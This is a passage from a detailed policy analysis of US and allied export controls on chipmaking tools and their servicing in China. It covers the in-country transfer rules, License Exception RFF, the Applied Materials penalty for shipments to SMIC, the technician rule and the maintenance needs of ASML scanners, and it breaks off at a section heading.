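US law can require a licence when a fab starts making 7 nm chips with an American machine that it bought for 28 nm chips, even though nothing crosses a border. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer as a change in an item's user or use within the same country. Section 744.23 covers these transfers as well as exports.

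Suppose an American company keeps spare pumps in a Shanghai warehouse for customers with older fabs. It can send a pump to a 28 nm fab without a licence if no other rule applies. To send it to a 7 nm fab across the road instead, the company needs a licence if it knows what that fab makes, even though the pump stays in the same city. If the 28 nm fab receives the pump and later moves it to its own 7 nm line, the change of use also counts as a transfer, and the fab has to apply for the licence.

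The earlier definition did not explicitly mention a change of use. When BIS proposed adding it, four commenters objected that this would extend the controls to events that exporters could neither know about nor prevent. BIS (2016) replied that officials approve a licence for the use described in the application and might have refused a licence for a different use. It also accepted that the foreign party may be responsible for getting permission. If something goes wrong, BIS assigns blame by looking at what each party did.

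BIS licences now carry a standard condition that forbids the buyer to transfer the item unless the new use is authorised or needs no licence. But a machine that could ship without a licence arrives with no such condition. The buyer is still subject to the general rule. To follow it, a Chinese fab would have to ask a foreign government for permission to change the recipe on its own machine. Fabs would know that BIS usually refuses, so few are likely to apply.

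The definition is also hard to apply when a fab converts only half of a building to 7 nm. The use of the machines in that half has clearly changed. The machines in the other half still make 28 nm chips, but new parts for them would need a licence because the facility now also makes advanced-node chips. It is less clear that those machines have undergone a transfer, since the fab is using them exactly as before.

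None of this applies to a foreign-made machine that is outside the EAR. A fab can change what it uses such a machine for without making a transfer as US rules define it.

### What a seller has to know

The licence requirement for advanced fabs applies "when you know" what the item is for, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it in its December 2023 answers. The EAR define knowledge to include both being certain of a fact and having reason to know it, meaning "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards what it has learned or deliberately avoids learning more, so a toolmaker can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask.

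The red flags that BIS added in December 2024 make this standard more concrete. They mostly concern facts that a seller would come across in ordinary business: a mismatched order or a buyer with no factory (Red Flags 20 and 21), a new customer's links to a listed one (24 and 25), or a request to service a machine with a doubtful licence history (22).

Suppose a supplier modified an etching machine for a fab that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later listed, and a start-up now orders the same modification. In its explanation of Red Flag 25, BIS reasons that the start-up may have taken over the listed fab's operations. Before shipping, the supplier has to find out why the start-up needs that design. If it ships without asking, and the start-up turns out to be running the listed fab's old line, BIS can cite the red flag as evidence that the supplier knew.

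Requiring sellers to resolve red flags is a sensible answer to wilful ignorance at the time of sale. It does less about what happens afterwards, because the seller needs further contact with the customer to notice anything. If a fab quietly converts its line and doesn't ask for parts, service or upgrades, the seller has no red flag to resolve.

BIS also has little experience using the broad definition. It told the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in 2024 that it had never brought a case for a knowing violation based on awareness of a high probability. The subcommittee's staff wanted BIS to start bringing such cases when a company ignores red flags, makes no serious inquiries and ends up violating the rules. They compared export controls to the American law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors used a similar standard under that law, and companies responded by investigating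 their agents and partners. The comparison is reasonable, but bribery is easier to prove because a bribe usually leaves a payment in the company's own accounts, while the evidence of a tool's use is in the customer's factory.

Knowledge matters more under section 744.23 than in most export cases. BIS can normally impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, and knowledge only makes the penalty heavier. But under section 744.23, whether the seller needed a licence depends on what it knew about the fab. If BIS cannot show that the seller knew or had reason to know that the fab made advanced-node chips, supplying an unlisted item may not have been a violation.

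BIS can avoid the problem by requiring a licence even when the seller doesn't know how the tool will be used, as it does for listed chipmaking equipment going to a fab whose node is unknown. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* describes the same approach in the 2022 controls on US persons. BIS argued that the Chinese government's policy of combining military and civilian research made it harder for Americans to tell what they were contributing to, so it required a licence even if they could not determine the precise use. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the seller, and some of the sales it holds up will be harmless.

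### License Exception RFF, a monitored end-use rule

BIS's most detailed attempt to track tools after delivery is License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF). Introduced in December 2024, it at first let one listed company buy older equipment without individual licences.

A shipment under RFF works like this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

1. At least 45 days before shipping, the exporter tells BIS who the user is, what it is sending, the price and the expected date.
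2. Within 30 days of installing chipmaking equipment, it sends an installation report.
3. Every year, it confirms that the installed equipment is not making advanced-node chips.
4. If it learns that the fab has started using the equipment for advanced-node chips, it has one business day to tell BIS.

The first two steps are fairly easy to check. BIS has time to object before the machine leaves, and an officer can use the installation report to find it later. Officials can compare the price and description with other export records.

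The yearly confirmation is the part that concerns use, and it comes from the exporter. BIS's explanation of the rule mentions end-use monitoring but no independent inspector to verify what the exporter reports. An exporter with engineers in the fab might have good grounds for its confirmation. An exporter without them would probably have to ask the customer, which would make the confirmation more recent than the customer's original statement but about as reliable. An honest report of a change would also end the exporter's sales to that fab under the exception.

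BIS expected about 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 yearly confirmations a year, so one confirmation would presumably cover several machines. It expected few or no one-day notices if exporters followed the other conditions. If none arrives, the fab may be keeping its promise, or the exporter may not have noticed a breach. BIS would need information from another source to tell which.

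The same December rule contains an exception for HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips, with a stronger check. In some cases an exporter can send memory to a packaging plant in China if the plant sends back the finished chips. The exporter has to count the memory units that return, and a difference of more than 1% from the number sent is a red flag. If the exporter can't explain the difference, it has to report it to BIS within 60 days. Memory units can be counted because each one ends up in a single product. An etching machine may process thousands of wafers a month for many years, so counting the machines doesn't help track the wafers. Under some proposals, the machines would record what they do.

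RFF also excludes the equipment in 3B001, 3B993 and several related entries, so BIS is testing its closest monitoring on tools it considers less sensitive. That is prudent, but a good record under RFF would therefore be weak evidence that the same paperwork could safely cover an immersion scanner.

### The Applied Materials case

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) concerns ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Between November 2020 and July 2022, Applied Materials made 54 unlicensed shipments of implanter equipment to SMIC and its subsidiaries and attempted two more. The goods were worth about $126 million.

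Applied Materials had built the equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to China. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on customers such as SMIC, it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the equipment and send it, with the remaining parts, to the company's subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there would finish and test it, then send it to SMIC.

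BIS told the company by letter on 25 September 2020 that many exports to SMIC now needed a licence. The next day, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. SMIC went onto the Entity List on 18 December, and the first shipment by the new route followed in March 2021. The company had also applied for licences, but it worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. It estimated that losing the implanter business would cost it $112–150 million a year.

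The company's trade staff believed that the work done in Korea made the equipment foreign. They relied on a test called "substantial transformation" and gave a lot of weight to the hours of labour in Korea. When a shipment passed their checklist, they manually overrode the block that the company's own software had placed on it. BIS answered that the test belongs to customs law and is not in the EAR. Production had begun in the United States in response to SMIC's orders, nearly all the parts came from Gloucester, and some modules had only been stored in Korea. The equipment was therefore still American, and the exemption for foreign goods with little US content did not apply.

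To prove the breach, BIS needed to know what equipment the company shipped, where it came from and who received it. It had the company's emails, and shipping documents that named SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. It did not have to show what SMIC made with the implanters. SMIC's processes range from 350 nm to 7 nm, and BIS did not tie the equipment to any one of them.

Of the 56 charges, 55 rest on SMIC's place on the Entity List. The other is for the attempted shipment in November 2020, before the listing, and rests on the September letter. BIS sent that letter because it saw an unacceptable risk of military use, but the letter named SMIC, so BIS had to prove only that the company tried to ship covered goods to a named customer without a licence. The end-use control in section 744.23 did not apply, because BIS did not create it until October 2022. The list of controlled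 items would not have stopped the shipments either, because most of the equipment fell under 3B991, which does not by itself require a licence for China.

The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, which BIS described as the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. BIS also said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible had left the company. The penalty is the second-highest in BIS's history, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*. The company must also carry out two audits of its chipmaking exports to China. If it doesn't pay or carry out the audits, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports. Freifeld and Ward of Reuters report that the company says the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have closed their related investigations.

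The fine came to about 1% of the company's revenue for fiscal year 2022. Whether a fine of this size deters others depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose a company's profit on an illegal sale is 40% of the price. A fine of twice the price wipes out the expected gain only if the chance of having to pay it is at least 20%. That chance may be realistic for shipments to a listed company, because the seller's own records name the customer, but it seems optimistic for sales to a fab that secretly changes what it makes. The threat of an export ban is probably a stronger deterrent for a company that earned about 90% of its revenue abroad.

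### Proving an end-use case

A case under section 744.23 against the supplier of an unlisted item would be harder to prove:

| What BIS has to show | Sale to a company on the Entity List | Sale to an unlisted fab that makes advanced-node chips |
|---|---|---|
| The item | It was subject to the EAR | It was subject to the EAR |
| The customer | Its name was on the list | The building made advanced-node chips when the item shipped |
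| What the seller knew | Not needed for a civil penalty | It knew, or had reason to know, what the building made |
| Likely evidence | Invoices, shipping papers | Production records, engineers' messages, chips traced to the building |

The best evidence would probably come from the seller. A service report that mentions 7 nm wafers, or an email in which an engineer worries about them, would help prove both what the fab made and what the seller knew. BIS can demand such records from an American company, but it has much less power over a Chinese fab. This gives sellers a reason to write less down, although the rule against wilful avoidance should limit this.

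BIS can act against a fab it suspects without having to prove that a particular machine has made a particular chip. It can put the company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. It can also send letters to suppliers, as it did over Hua Hong. BIS can then use shipping papers to enforce the restriction, as it did against Applied Materials.

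The disadvantage is that BIS may cut off a fab that has done nothing wrong, or act too late to stop one that has. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. BIS found that most had needed no licence at the time and that many are still running. A new listing can block further shipments of machines and spare parts, but it doesn't remove the machines already in the fab.

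## Withdrawing technicians and parts: whom the rules reach

US law can restrict the servicing of a machine already in a Chinese fab by regulating the technician, the parts or software the repair needs, or the tool itself. In October 2022 the technician rule made toolmakers pull American staff out of Chinese fabs. The rule is now much narrower and no longer stops Americans who work for ASML. Outside the United States, it has never stopped Dutch engineers or Chinese repair companies. The rules on parts are broader because they apply no matter who does the work, but they exempt most shipments from the Netherlands and Japan.

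### What brings a repair under US law

An American machine that needs repair is subject to the EAR wherever it is, and so are American spare parts, software and repair instructions. The end-use control in section 744.23 requires a licence to supply any of these to a fab known to make advanced-node chips. If the machine and the part are both foreign and outside the EAR, US law can regulate only the people and companies involved. Section 744.6 covers that case, and its chipmaking clauses apply only to items that are not subject to the EAR.

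The tool's history can matter too. Red Flag 22 warns companies against servicing a machine that may have reached the fab without a required licence, but it doesn't help with machines that arrived legally.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made one permission for parts depend on which tool they are for. Exporters cannot use License Exception RFF, the monitored permission for older equipment, to maintain or repair certain sensitive tools that arrived before 5 December 2024. An exporter could therefore send a pump under RFF for an ordinary machine but not for a node-agnostic deposition machine in the same room. If the pump fits both, the exporter has to trust the fab to install it in the ordinary machine.

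### What the technician rule covers

A US person can be an individual or a company. The January 2023 answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security include the foreign branches of American companies in the definition, along with anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer who diagnoses a fault by video while visiting California is a US person during the visit. An American company's subsidiary incorporated in China is not a US person, although its parent is.

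The rule applies to a US person who authorises a shipment, makes the delivery, or services the item, which includes installing and refurbishing it. The text of section 744.6 in the eCFR, as it stood in August 2026, sets out three cases:

| Foreign-made item outside the EAR | Fab in China | Licence to authorise or deliver | Licence to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any item used to make chips | Chinese-owned, known to make advanced-node chips | Yes | Yes |
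| Equipment, materials, software or technology matching an electronics entry on the control list | Chinese-owned, node unknown | Yes | Yes |
| The most sensitive tools in 3B001 and 3B002, with related software and technology | Any | Yes | Only if the fab makes advanced-node chips |

The last row means, oddly, that an American working for a Chinese repair company may fix a sensitive foreign etching machine in a fab known to make only 28 nm chips, but needs a licence to deliver the same machine there. When asked whether the rule on authorising and delivering was also limited to advanced fabs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its answer with "Yes" but then explained that the exclusion for older fabs covers only servicing. In its next answer, BIS said that the type of fab is not relevant to that rule, which matches the regulation.

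The word "authorise" extends the rule to managers who never touch a machine. A US citizen who runs a Chinese parts supplier needs a licence to approve a shipment of Japanese valves to a 7 nm fab. The clerk who books the freight doesn't need one, because the section excludes people who only do administrative work or carry out somebody else's decision.

As under section 744.23, no licence exception applies, and BIS usually presumes it will refuse applications for Chinese-owned fabs. Officials also consider "contract sanctity", meaning respect for agreements already signed, which could help a company with a long service contract. The section includes no guidance on how much weight it carries.

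### The withdrawals of October 2022

BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022, and the technician control took effect on 12 October. That day the Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had paused support for machines at YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND memory, stopped installing new ones and begun pulling out staff stationed at the plant. YMTC made chips with 128 layers or more, so it met the definition of an advanced fab. Its American suppliers began withdrawing because of a rule about what the factory made, two months before BIS added the company to the Entity List in December.

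On the same day, according to press reports, ASML told its US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China, directly or indirectly, while it worked out which fabs the rule affected. The instruction covered US citizens, permanent residents and foreigners living in the United States. The companies did not say publicly how many people they withdrew.

ASML's instruction went further than the rule by also covering fabs that made only older chips, which protected the company from mistakes there. This was a reasonable reaction to five days' notice. The licence requirement could apply even if an American engineer did not know what the fab made, and an engineer may work at several fabs in a month. In later answers, BIS told US persons to check public information, market data, the capability of the item and the customer's own statement of its use, which was more than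 an engineer could have done on arriving at a fab.

The original control also covered foreign-owned advanced fabs in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers. BIS confirmed in the January 2023 answers that it had issued authorisations "in limited circumstance" to let some operations continue. The controls in the first two rows of the table now apply only to Chinese-owned fabs, which removed much of the problem for foreign-owned ones.

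### The exclusions that followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, and the changes took effect on 17 November, about thirteen months after the withdrawals. One exclusion exempts individual Americans, and foreigners working in the United States, if their employer is based in the United States or a partner country and doesn't have a Chinese majority owner. The other covers servicing sensitive tools at older fabs.

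Whether the exclusion for individuals applies to a job depends on which company they are doing it for. In the regulation's example, a freelancer who works for both an allied company and one based elsewhere can repair a machine for the allied company without a licence, but needs one to do the same work for the other.

The rules still cover American companies. When a commenter asked what it meant to exempt a company's employees but not the company, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the aim was to "eliminate discrimination" against US persons employed by foreign companies in allied countries. In 2022 ASML could comply by sending a Dutch engineer instead of an American one, so the fab got the same repair and the rule mainly hurt the American engineer.

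Lam Research needs a licence to repair a foreign-made machine at an advanced Chinese fab, even though the engineer it sends does not. The same applies to ASML's American subsidiary, because it is organised under US law, but not to ASML's Dutch parent. If an American engineer services a Dutch scanner in Shanghai, whether a licence is needed may depend on which ASML company took on the work. BIS's answers don't cover this case.

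The technician rule now mainly affects American companies that service foreign machines, and Americans who work for Chinese firms or for firms in countries outside the partner groups. These employees may be few, but they can include managers and process experts whose knowledge is hard to replace. BIS has also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to hire experienced staff from Lam or Applied Materials, at least when the job involves advanced fabs and the recruit is a US person.

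Section 744.6 doesn't restrict a Chinese repair company with no American staff. The company can hire engineers who learned the work at a foreign toolmaker, and if they are Chinese citizens living in China, the rule doesn't restrict what they do there. BIS could put the company on the Entity List, but that would restrict the goods, software and technology that others supply to it, not the repair work its engineers do.

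### How one chip can bring a part under US rules

Whether the EAR apply to a foreign-made part usually depends on what share of its value comes from controlled US content. For goods going to China, the threshold is normally 25%, and a part below it is outside the EAR unless another rule applies.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the US-content threshold at zero for certain foreign-made equipment that contains a US-origin chip. One part of the change covers the most sensitive tools going to China, and the other covers most other chipmaking equipment going to a Footnote 5 company. Suppose a Korean firm makes a listed control unit worth $40,000 with one American chip that costs $2. The US content is 0.005% of the value, far below the old threshold, but under the new rule it is enough to bring the unit under US export controls.

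BIS also wrote two foreign direct product rules that divide the same way. One covers the most sensitive tools going to China, whoever the buyer is. The other covers a wider range of equipment when a Footnote 5 company is involved in the deal, even if that company only ordered the equipment that someone else will build the part into. Both rules can cover specially designed parts and accessories as well as whole machines, depending on the list entry.

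A foreign-made item meets the technical test in these rules if any of the following is true:

- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is itself the product of such technology or software.
- It contains a component from such a plant.

The last condition matters most for servicing, because many replacement modules contain chips, and fabs nearly everywhere use American tools. A Taiwanese chip in a Korean control unit can bring the unit within the rule even if no American company made anything in it. BIS counts packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, so an American machine used for either could also be enough.

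Under Red Flag 26, if a foreign-made item matches the relevant list entry and contains at least one chip, the seller must treat it as likely to meet the test and resolve the question before shipping. In theory the seller could rebut this presumption by tracing every chip to a factory without American tools. Few are likely to succeed, because BIS said its supply-chain data allowed it to presume that any chip had passed through at least one qualifying tool.

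Allen and Goldston of CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), conclude that "effectively all chips on earth" now count as US-origin. That is a fair description of the result, though two provisions produce it. The zero threshold applies to chips of US origin, and the foreign direct product rules add chips made elsewhere with American tools. The expansion also dealt with an earlier weakness they describe, in which Chinese firms got American companies' controlled components and spare parts through partners abroad.

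The new rules still leave gaps. Red Flag 26 doesn't apply to a seal, a lens or a length of pipe because these parts contain no chip, although they could meet the test in another way. The rules also cover goods but not software, so a software update that a Dutch company writes in the Netherlands would need some other connection to the United States before the EAR applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has left some doubt about whether ordinary American spare parts need a licence. In one answer, it says that fitting an unlisted part for a repair is neither development nor production. Read alone, that would let an American company send screws and pumps to a 7 nm fab. But in the next answer, the Bureau requires a licence for unlisted repair instructions going to the same kind of fab. The two answers are consistent if the first means only that repairing a machine isn't producing a machine,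 since the repaired machine still produces chips. On that reading the pump needs a licence, and a cautious exporter would apply for one.

### Why it matters where the part ships from

The foreign direct product rules mostly leave allied governments to control their own companies' exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the exempt countries in a supplement to the EAR and explains that they belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the authority to restrict key tools. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. For the most sensitive tools, companies in a country that has adopted equivalent controls can also be exempt, unless they are Chinese-owned.

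The exemption depends on the place of shipment as well as the nationality of the company. Take a kit that raises the output of one of ASML's NXT:1980i scanners by 2%. It falls under entry 3B993, since it passes the 1% limit. Suppose it contains a chip and is meant for a Footnote 5 fab in Shanghai:

| Where ASML supplies the kit from | US licence under the Footnote 5 rule? |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands | No |
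| A parts centre in Singapore | Yes |
| General stock in a Shanghai warehouse | Yes |
| A Shanghai warehouse, with this fab already named as the user when the kit left the Netherlands | No |

The last two rows differ because BIS regulates a change of user or use within China, and moving an item from a warehouse to the fab it was always meant for is not such a change. Toolmakers keep general stocks near their customers because a fab loses money every hour a scanner stands idle. The rule pushes them either to ship each sensitive item from Europe for a named customer, which is slower, or to predict which customer's machine will break.

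The US government has accepted an ally's licensing in place of its own for two ASML tools, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. After the US restricted them in October 2023, members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled with two sets of licensing requirements, according to *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report carried by XM. Once the Dutch government had listed both models, ASML would apply to it for export licenses instead of to the US government, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

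This arrangement avoids a conflict between allies, but the two governments may decide differently. Allen and Goldston describe the American requirement as a ban in practice because BIS usually presumes refusal. They cite a 2023 report that Japan would not apply such a presumption. Whether an exempt shipment can go ahead therefore depends on the policy of the country that sends it.

### What allied law can do about services

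The law distinguishes controlled goods from controlled services. The Dutch government can require an export licence for a listed component that a Dutch engineer carries to Shanghai, but there may be nothing for a licence to cover if the engineer brings only hand tools and tightens a loose fitting.

Allen and Goldston compared the laws of several US allies and found that these countries control services only for a few purposes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's rules also cover services for military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and for parts of illegally exported military items. The Dutch Strategic Services Act of 2011 adopts the EU provisions. Japan's authority over services concerns weapons of mass destruction. None of these governments treats repairing a scanner at an advanced fab as covered by its rules.

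The American rule, section 744.6, has the same origin and traditionally dealt with support for weapons of mass destruction and similar uses. In October 2022 BIS took the new position that helping China make advanced-node chips "could involve 'support'" for such weapons, and required licences on that basis. The United States and its allies therefore differ partly in how they interpret their rules. A Dutch or Japanese government that adopted BIS's view might be able to control technicians under existing law. It would have to defend the claim that fixing a machine that makes phone processors contributes to weapons of mass destruction, and so far none has tried.

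The Netherlands and Japan have stronger powers over goods. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used it for chipmaking tools in 2023. Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which covers goods and technology in separate articles. Both countries can add spare parts, software and technical know-how to their control lists, and most serious repairs need at least one of these.

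Neither has used anything like the Entity List against Chinese chipmakers, at least not publicly. The Dutch government has no end-user list, so it cannot announce that SMIC needs a licence for every pump. But when Dutch officials decide on an application for a listed part, they consider the end user and the intended use in each case, so they can treat SMIC differently from another customer.

Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal then taking shape with the Netherlands and Japan would not restrict their citizens' support for advanced chipmaking in China. He concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies would be able to supply items and services that their American competitors could not. In a study two years later, Allen and Goldston found the same gap in services.

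Some allies restrict similar activities under their own laws. South Korea has used a law against leaking industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, and Taiwan restricts how its citizens and companies can support the Chinese chip industry. These measures protect domestic industry more than they enforce American controls, but they show that democratic governments can restrict this kind of work.

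National control lists also may not cover goods made abroad. After Japan began requiring licences in 2019 to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries there, a World Bank analysis found. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so it could not control what those subsidiaries made. A toolmaker could in principle move production of spare parts abroad in the same way, though this would be harder for parts that take years of specialised experience to make.

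### The Dutch licence for parts and updates

In March 2024 the US government began to press its allies publicly over service contracts. Reuters reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the bureau's annual conference that the United States wanted allies to stop servicing key components of chipmaking tools in China. About a week later, it reported that Estevez would raise ASML's service contracts in talks with the Dutch government. That month American officials were also asking Germany to block shipments to China of optical parts made by Carl Zeiss, which supplies ASML's lenses and mirrors. Allen and Goldston record that the German government was reluctant.

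The request was for companies to break off agreements they had already signed, not only to stop new sales. It also went further than section 744.6, which by then let Americans at ASML do the same work.

In response, the Dutch foreign ministry said on 10 September 2024 that ASML needed a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for machines it had already sold to Chinese customers, if those machines now fell under export restrictions. The requirement covered the two models added to the Dutch list a few days earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The ministry indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing.

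A machine that was unrestricted when the fab bought it can therefore come to depend on Dutch permission later. This matters more than one might infer from the small number of recent licences, because Chinese fabs stocked up before the Dutch rules took effect. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan.

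It is less clear whether the government has ever refused permission. Allen and Goldston write that it "allegedly declined to renew" ASML's licence to service and supply parts for systems in China. They cite a Bloomberg article of 29 August 2024, which is weak evidence of a refusal because it came out before the ministry's statement and was about what the government was expected to do when licences expired at the end of that year.

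No later public decision on the licence was known as of early December 2026. In November, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the MATCH Act, the pending US bill that would bar ASML from servicing machines already sold in China, went "far, far too far" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). This suggests that the government still considered ASML's service business there worth defending. Most likely, the Dutch government has kept the licence requirement and approves at least some of the work.

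For a customer, a license requirement with regular approvals is quite different from a ban. But the government can change its policy on the next application without passing a new law, so a fab can't know that approvals will continue for as long as it needs the scanner.

### One repair, three engineers

Suppose a Chinese-owned fab in Shanghai makes 7 nm chips, and everyone involved knows it. The fab is not on the Entity List, and its immersion scanner, which ASML delivered from the Netherlands in 2021, is outside the EAR. A water pump in the scanner fails. The fab can replace it with an American pump or with a German one that contains no chips and has no other connection to the United States. Both are ordinary industrial pumps that are not on any control list.

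| Who does the repair | With the German pump | With the American pump |
|---|---|---|
| US engineer employed by a Chinese repair company | US licence for the engineer's work | US licences for the work and the pump |
| Dutch engineer employed by ASML | No US licence | US licence for the pump |
| Chinese engineer employed by a local contractor | No US licence | US licence for the pump |

(The right-hand column follows the stricter reading of BIS's answer about repair parts.)

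If the American engineer moves to ASML, the first row becomes the same as the second. If the fab makes only 28 nm chips and everyone knows it, none of the work in the table needs a US licence. The work is the same in every row, and whenever the law allows it, the fab gets a working scanner.

Even the Chinese contractor would need a licence to fit the American pump in this fab, but BIS would have trouble enforcing that. If the contractor bought the pump from a distributor for an older fab and then fitted it in this one, it should have applied for a licence to change the user within China. BIS is unlikely to find out. It has more influence over the American manufacturer, which would have to explain why it ignored any warning signs when it sold the pump. The contractor can also avoid the licence requirement by buying the German pump.

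Suppose the failed part is a module that ASML developed specially for its scanners. The Dutch engineer can still travel without a US licence, but ASML needs a Dutch licence to send the module if the scanner is on the Dutch list. If the module is on the US list and contains a chip, Red Flag 26 also applies, because the Footnote 5 rule has covered unlisted fabs like this one since January 2025. That rule exempts shipments straight from the Netherlands but might not exempt one from a parts centre in Singapore. The Chinese contractor is still free to do the work, but the only obvious sources for the module are a dismantled scanner or a Chinese manufacturer that has learned to copy it.

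## What happens to installed tools when support stops

A chipmaking tool can keep working after its maker stops supporting it, but it tends to break down more often, take longer to repair and lose accuracy. How quickly this happens is uncertain. SMIC has kept making advanced chips since it lost American support in 2022, but it could still get support from ASML, whose scanners are probably the hardest tools to maintain without the manufacturer.

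### What keeps a tool productive

A scanner in a busy fab moves thousands of wafers a day under its lens and has to position each one to within a few nanometres. The fab's own staff do routine maintenance, but some work needs parts, instruments and software that only the manufacturer has. The intervals below are rough because ASML doesn't publish a full maintenance schedule, and they vary with the model and workload.

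| Work on an immersion scanner | Rough interval | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running test wafers and correcting overlay and focus | Days | The fab |
| Changing filters and cleaning the parts that hold the water under the lens | Weeks to months | The fab, mostly with ASML's parts |
| Replacing worn laser modules | About a year | The laser's maker |
| Replacing stage parts, sensors and the table that holds the wafer | Years, or after a failure | ASML |
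| Recalibrating the machine after a major repair | After the repair | ASML, with its own instruments and software |
| Replacing the main lens | Rarely, if ever | ASML and Zeiss |
| Updating software and diagnosing unusual faults | Irregular | ASML |

Recalibration is probably harder to replace than any single part. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times explains that an immersion scanner's two stages carry wafers under the lens with sub-nanometre accuracy, and that removing one without factory calibration can make the machine lose an alignment that even field engineers struggle to restore. A contractor may therefore have the right part and still be unable to restore the scanner's accuracy.

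Faults are expensive even when ASML services the machines. ASML's *Customer support* puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, a day's stoppage would cost €2.9 million. The company has about 10,000 support staff, who work around the clock and use the machines' data to predict faults.

Etching machines are easier to maintain. The plasma wears away the rings and liners around the wafer, so fab staff open the chamber every few weeks or months to clean it and replace the worn parts. Independent firms can make many of these parts from silicon, quartz or ceramic. The power supplies and control software are harder to replace, but a fab usually has many similar chambers, so the others can take over the work when one fails.

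### The six-month claim

Fedasiuk and Torres write that China's immersion scanners "require specialized maintenance approximately every six months", and that ASML often does the work on site. They don't say which maintenance they mean. One way to check whether the figure is plausible is to look at the light source, whose parts wear out with use.

A typical laser for these scanners fires 6,000 pulses a second during an exposure. If the scanner takes 0.05 seconds to expose one section of the wafer, that section needs 300 pulses. With 96 sections on a wafer and 4,000 passes a day, the laser fires

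300 × 96 × 4,000 × 365 ≈ 42 billion pulses a year

The chambers that generate the light last tens of billions of pulses. If one lasts 30 to 60 billion, the fab has to replace it every 9 to 17 months. Other modules wear out on their own schedules, so a busy machine plausibly needs a specialist visit about twice a year.

But the figure doesn't show that a scanner would stop six months after ASML left. A fab can postpone some planned maintenance, though this leads to more faults, and it can do other maintenance itself if it has the parts. Running the machine less also makes its modules last longer. Fedasiuk and Torres claim only that the Chinese fleet "could remain operational indefinitely" if servicing continues. That is probably right, but it is little help in estimating how long the fleet would last without servicing.

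### The machines in China and the money from servicing them

No official count of the ASML scanners working in China is public. IO+ puts the number of DUV machines at more than 300. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, estimates 350 immersion scanners worth over $25 billion. IO+ is probably also counting only immersion scanners, because a fleet that included dry ones would be much larger than 300. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers, found that China took most of the immersion machines and most of the dry ones that year.

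Many of the machines are fairly new. According to IO+, Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At $70–90 million each, that would buy 144 to 186 immersion scanners, or roughly half the fleet, but the true number is lower because some of the money went on dry scanners. Some of the restricted models, however, use technology that is 10 to 12 years old.

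Some tools may hardly have run. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had bought. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* takes this as confirmation that many tools were still awaiting installation. A fleet of newer tools, some not yet installed, would probably keep working without support for longer than an old one.

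Servicing is a large business for the toolmakers. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) gives these figures:

- **ASML** earned €2.762 billion from maintenance and upgrades worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its revenue.
- **Tokyo Electron** earned ¥626 billion from parts, maintenance and modifications in the year to March 2026. China provided 34.1% of the company's total revenue. If its share of service revenue was the same, Chinese customers paid about ¥213 billion of this.

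IO+ reports that estimates of ASML's service revenue in China usually fall between $1 billion and $1.5 billion a year. That is $3–4 million for each of 350 immersion scanners, though the real average is lower because the total also covers dry machines. A year's service for one scanner therefore costs a fab about as much as a day of lost production at ASML's figure, which helps explain why fabs pay for it.

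ASML earns much more in China from selling new machines than from servicing installed ones. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that the company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, which would be close to €9 billion on its own forecast. ASML could therefore afford to lose the service revenue more easily than the new sales, though Chinese customers might buy fewer machines if ASML could not promise to maintain them.

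### What happened at three companies

#### Fujian Jinhua

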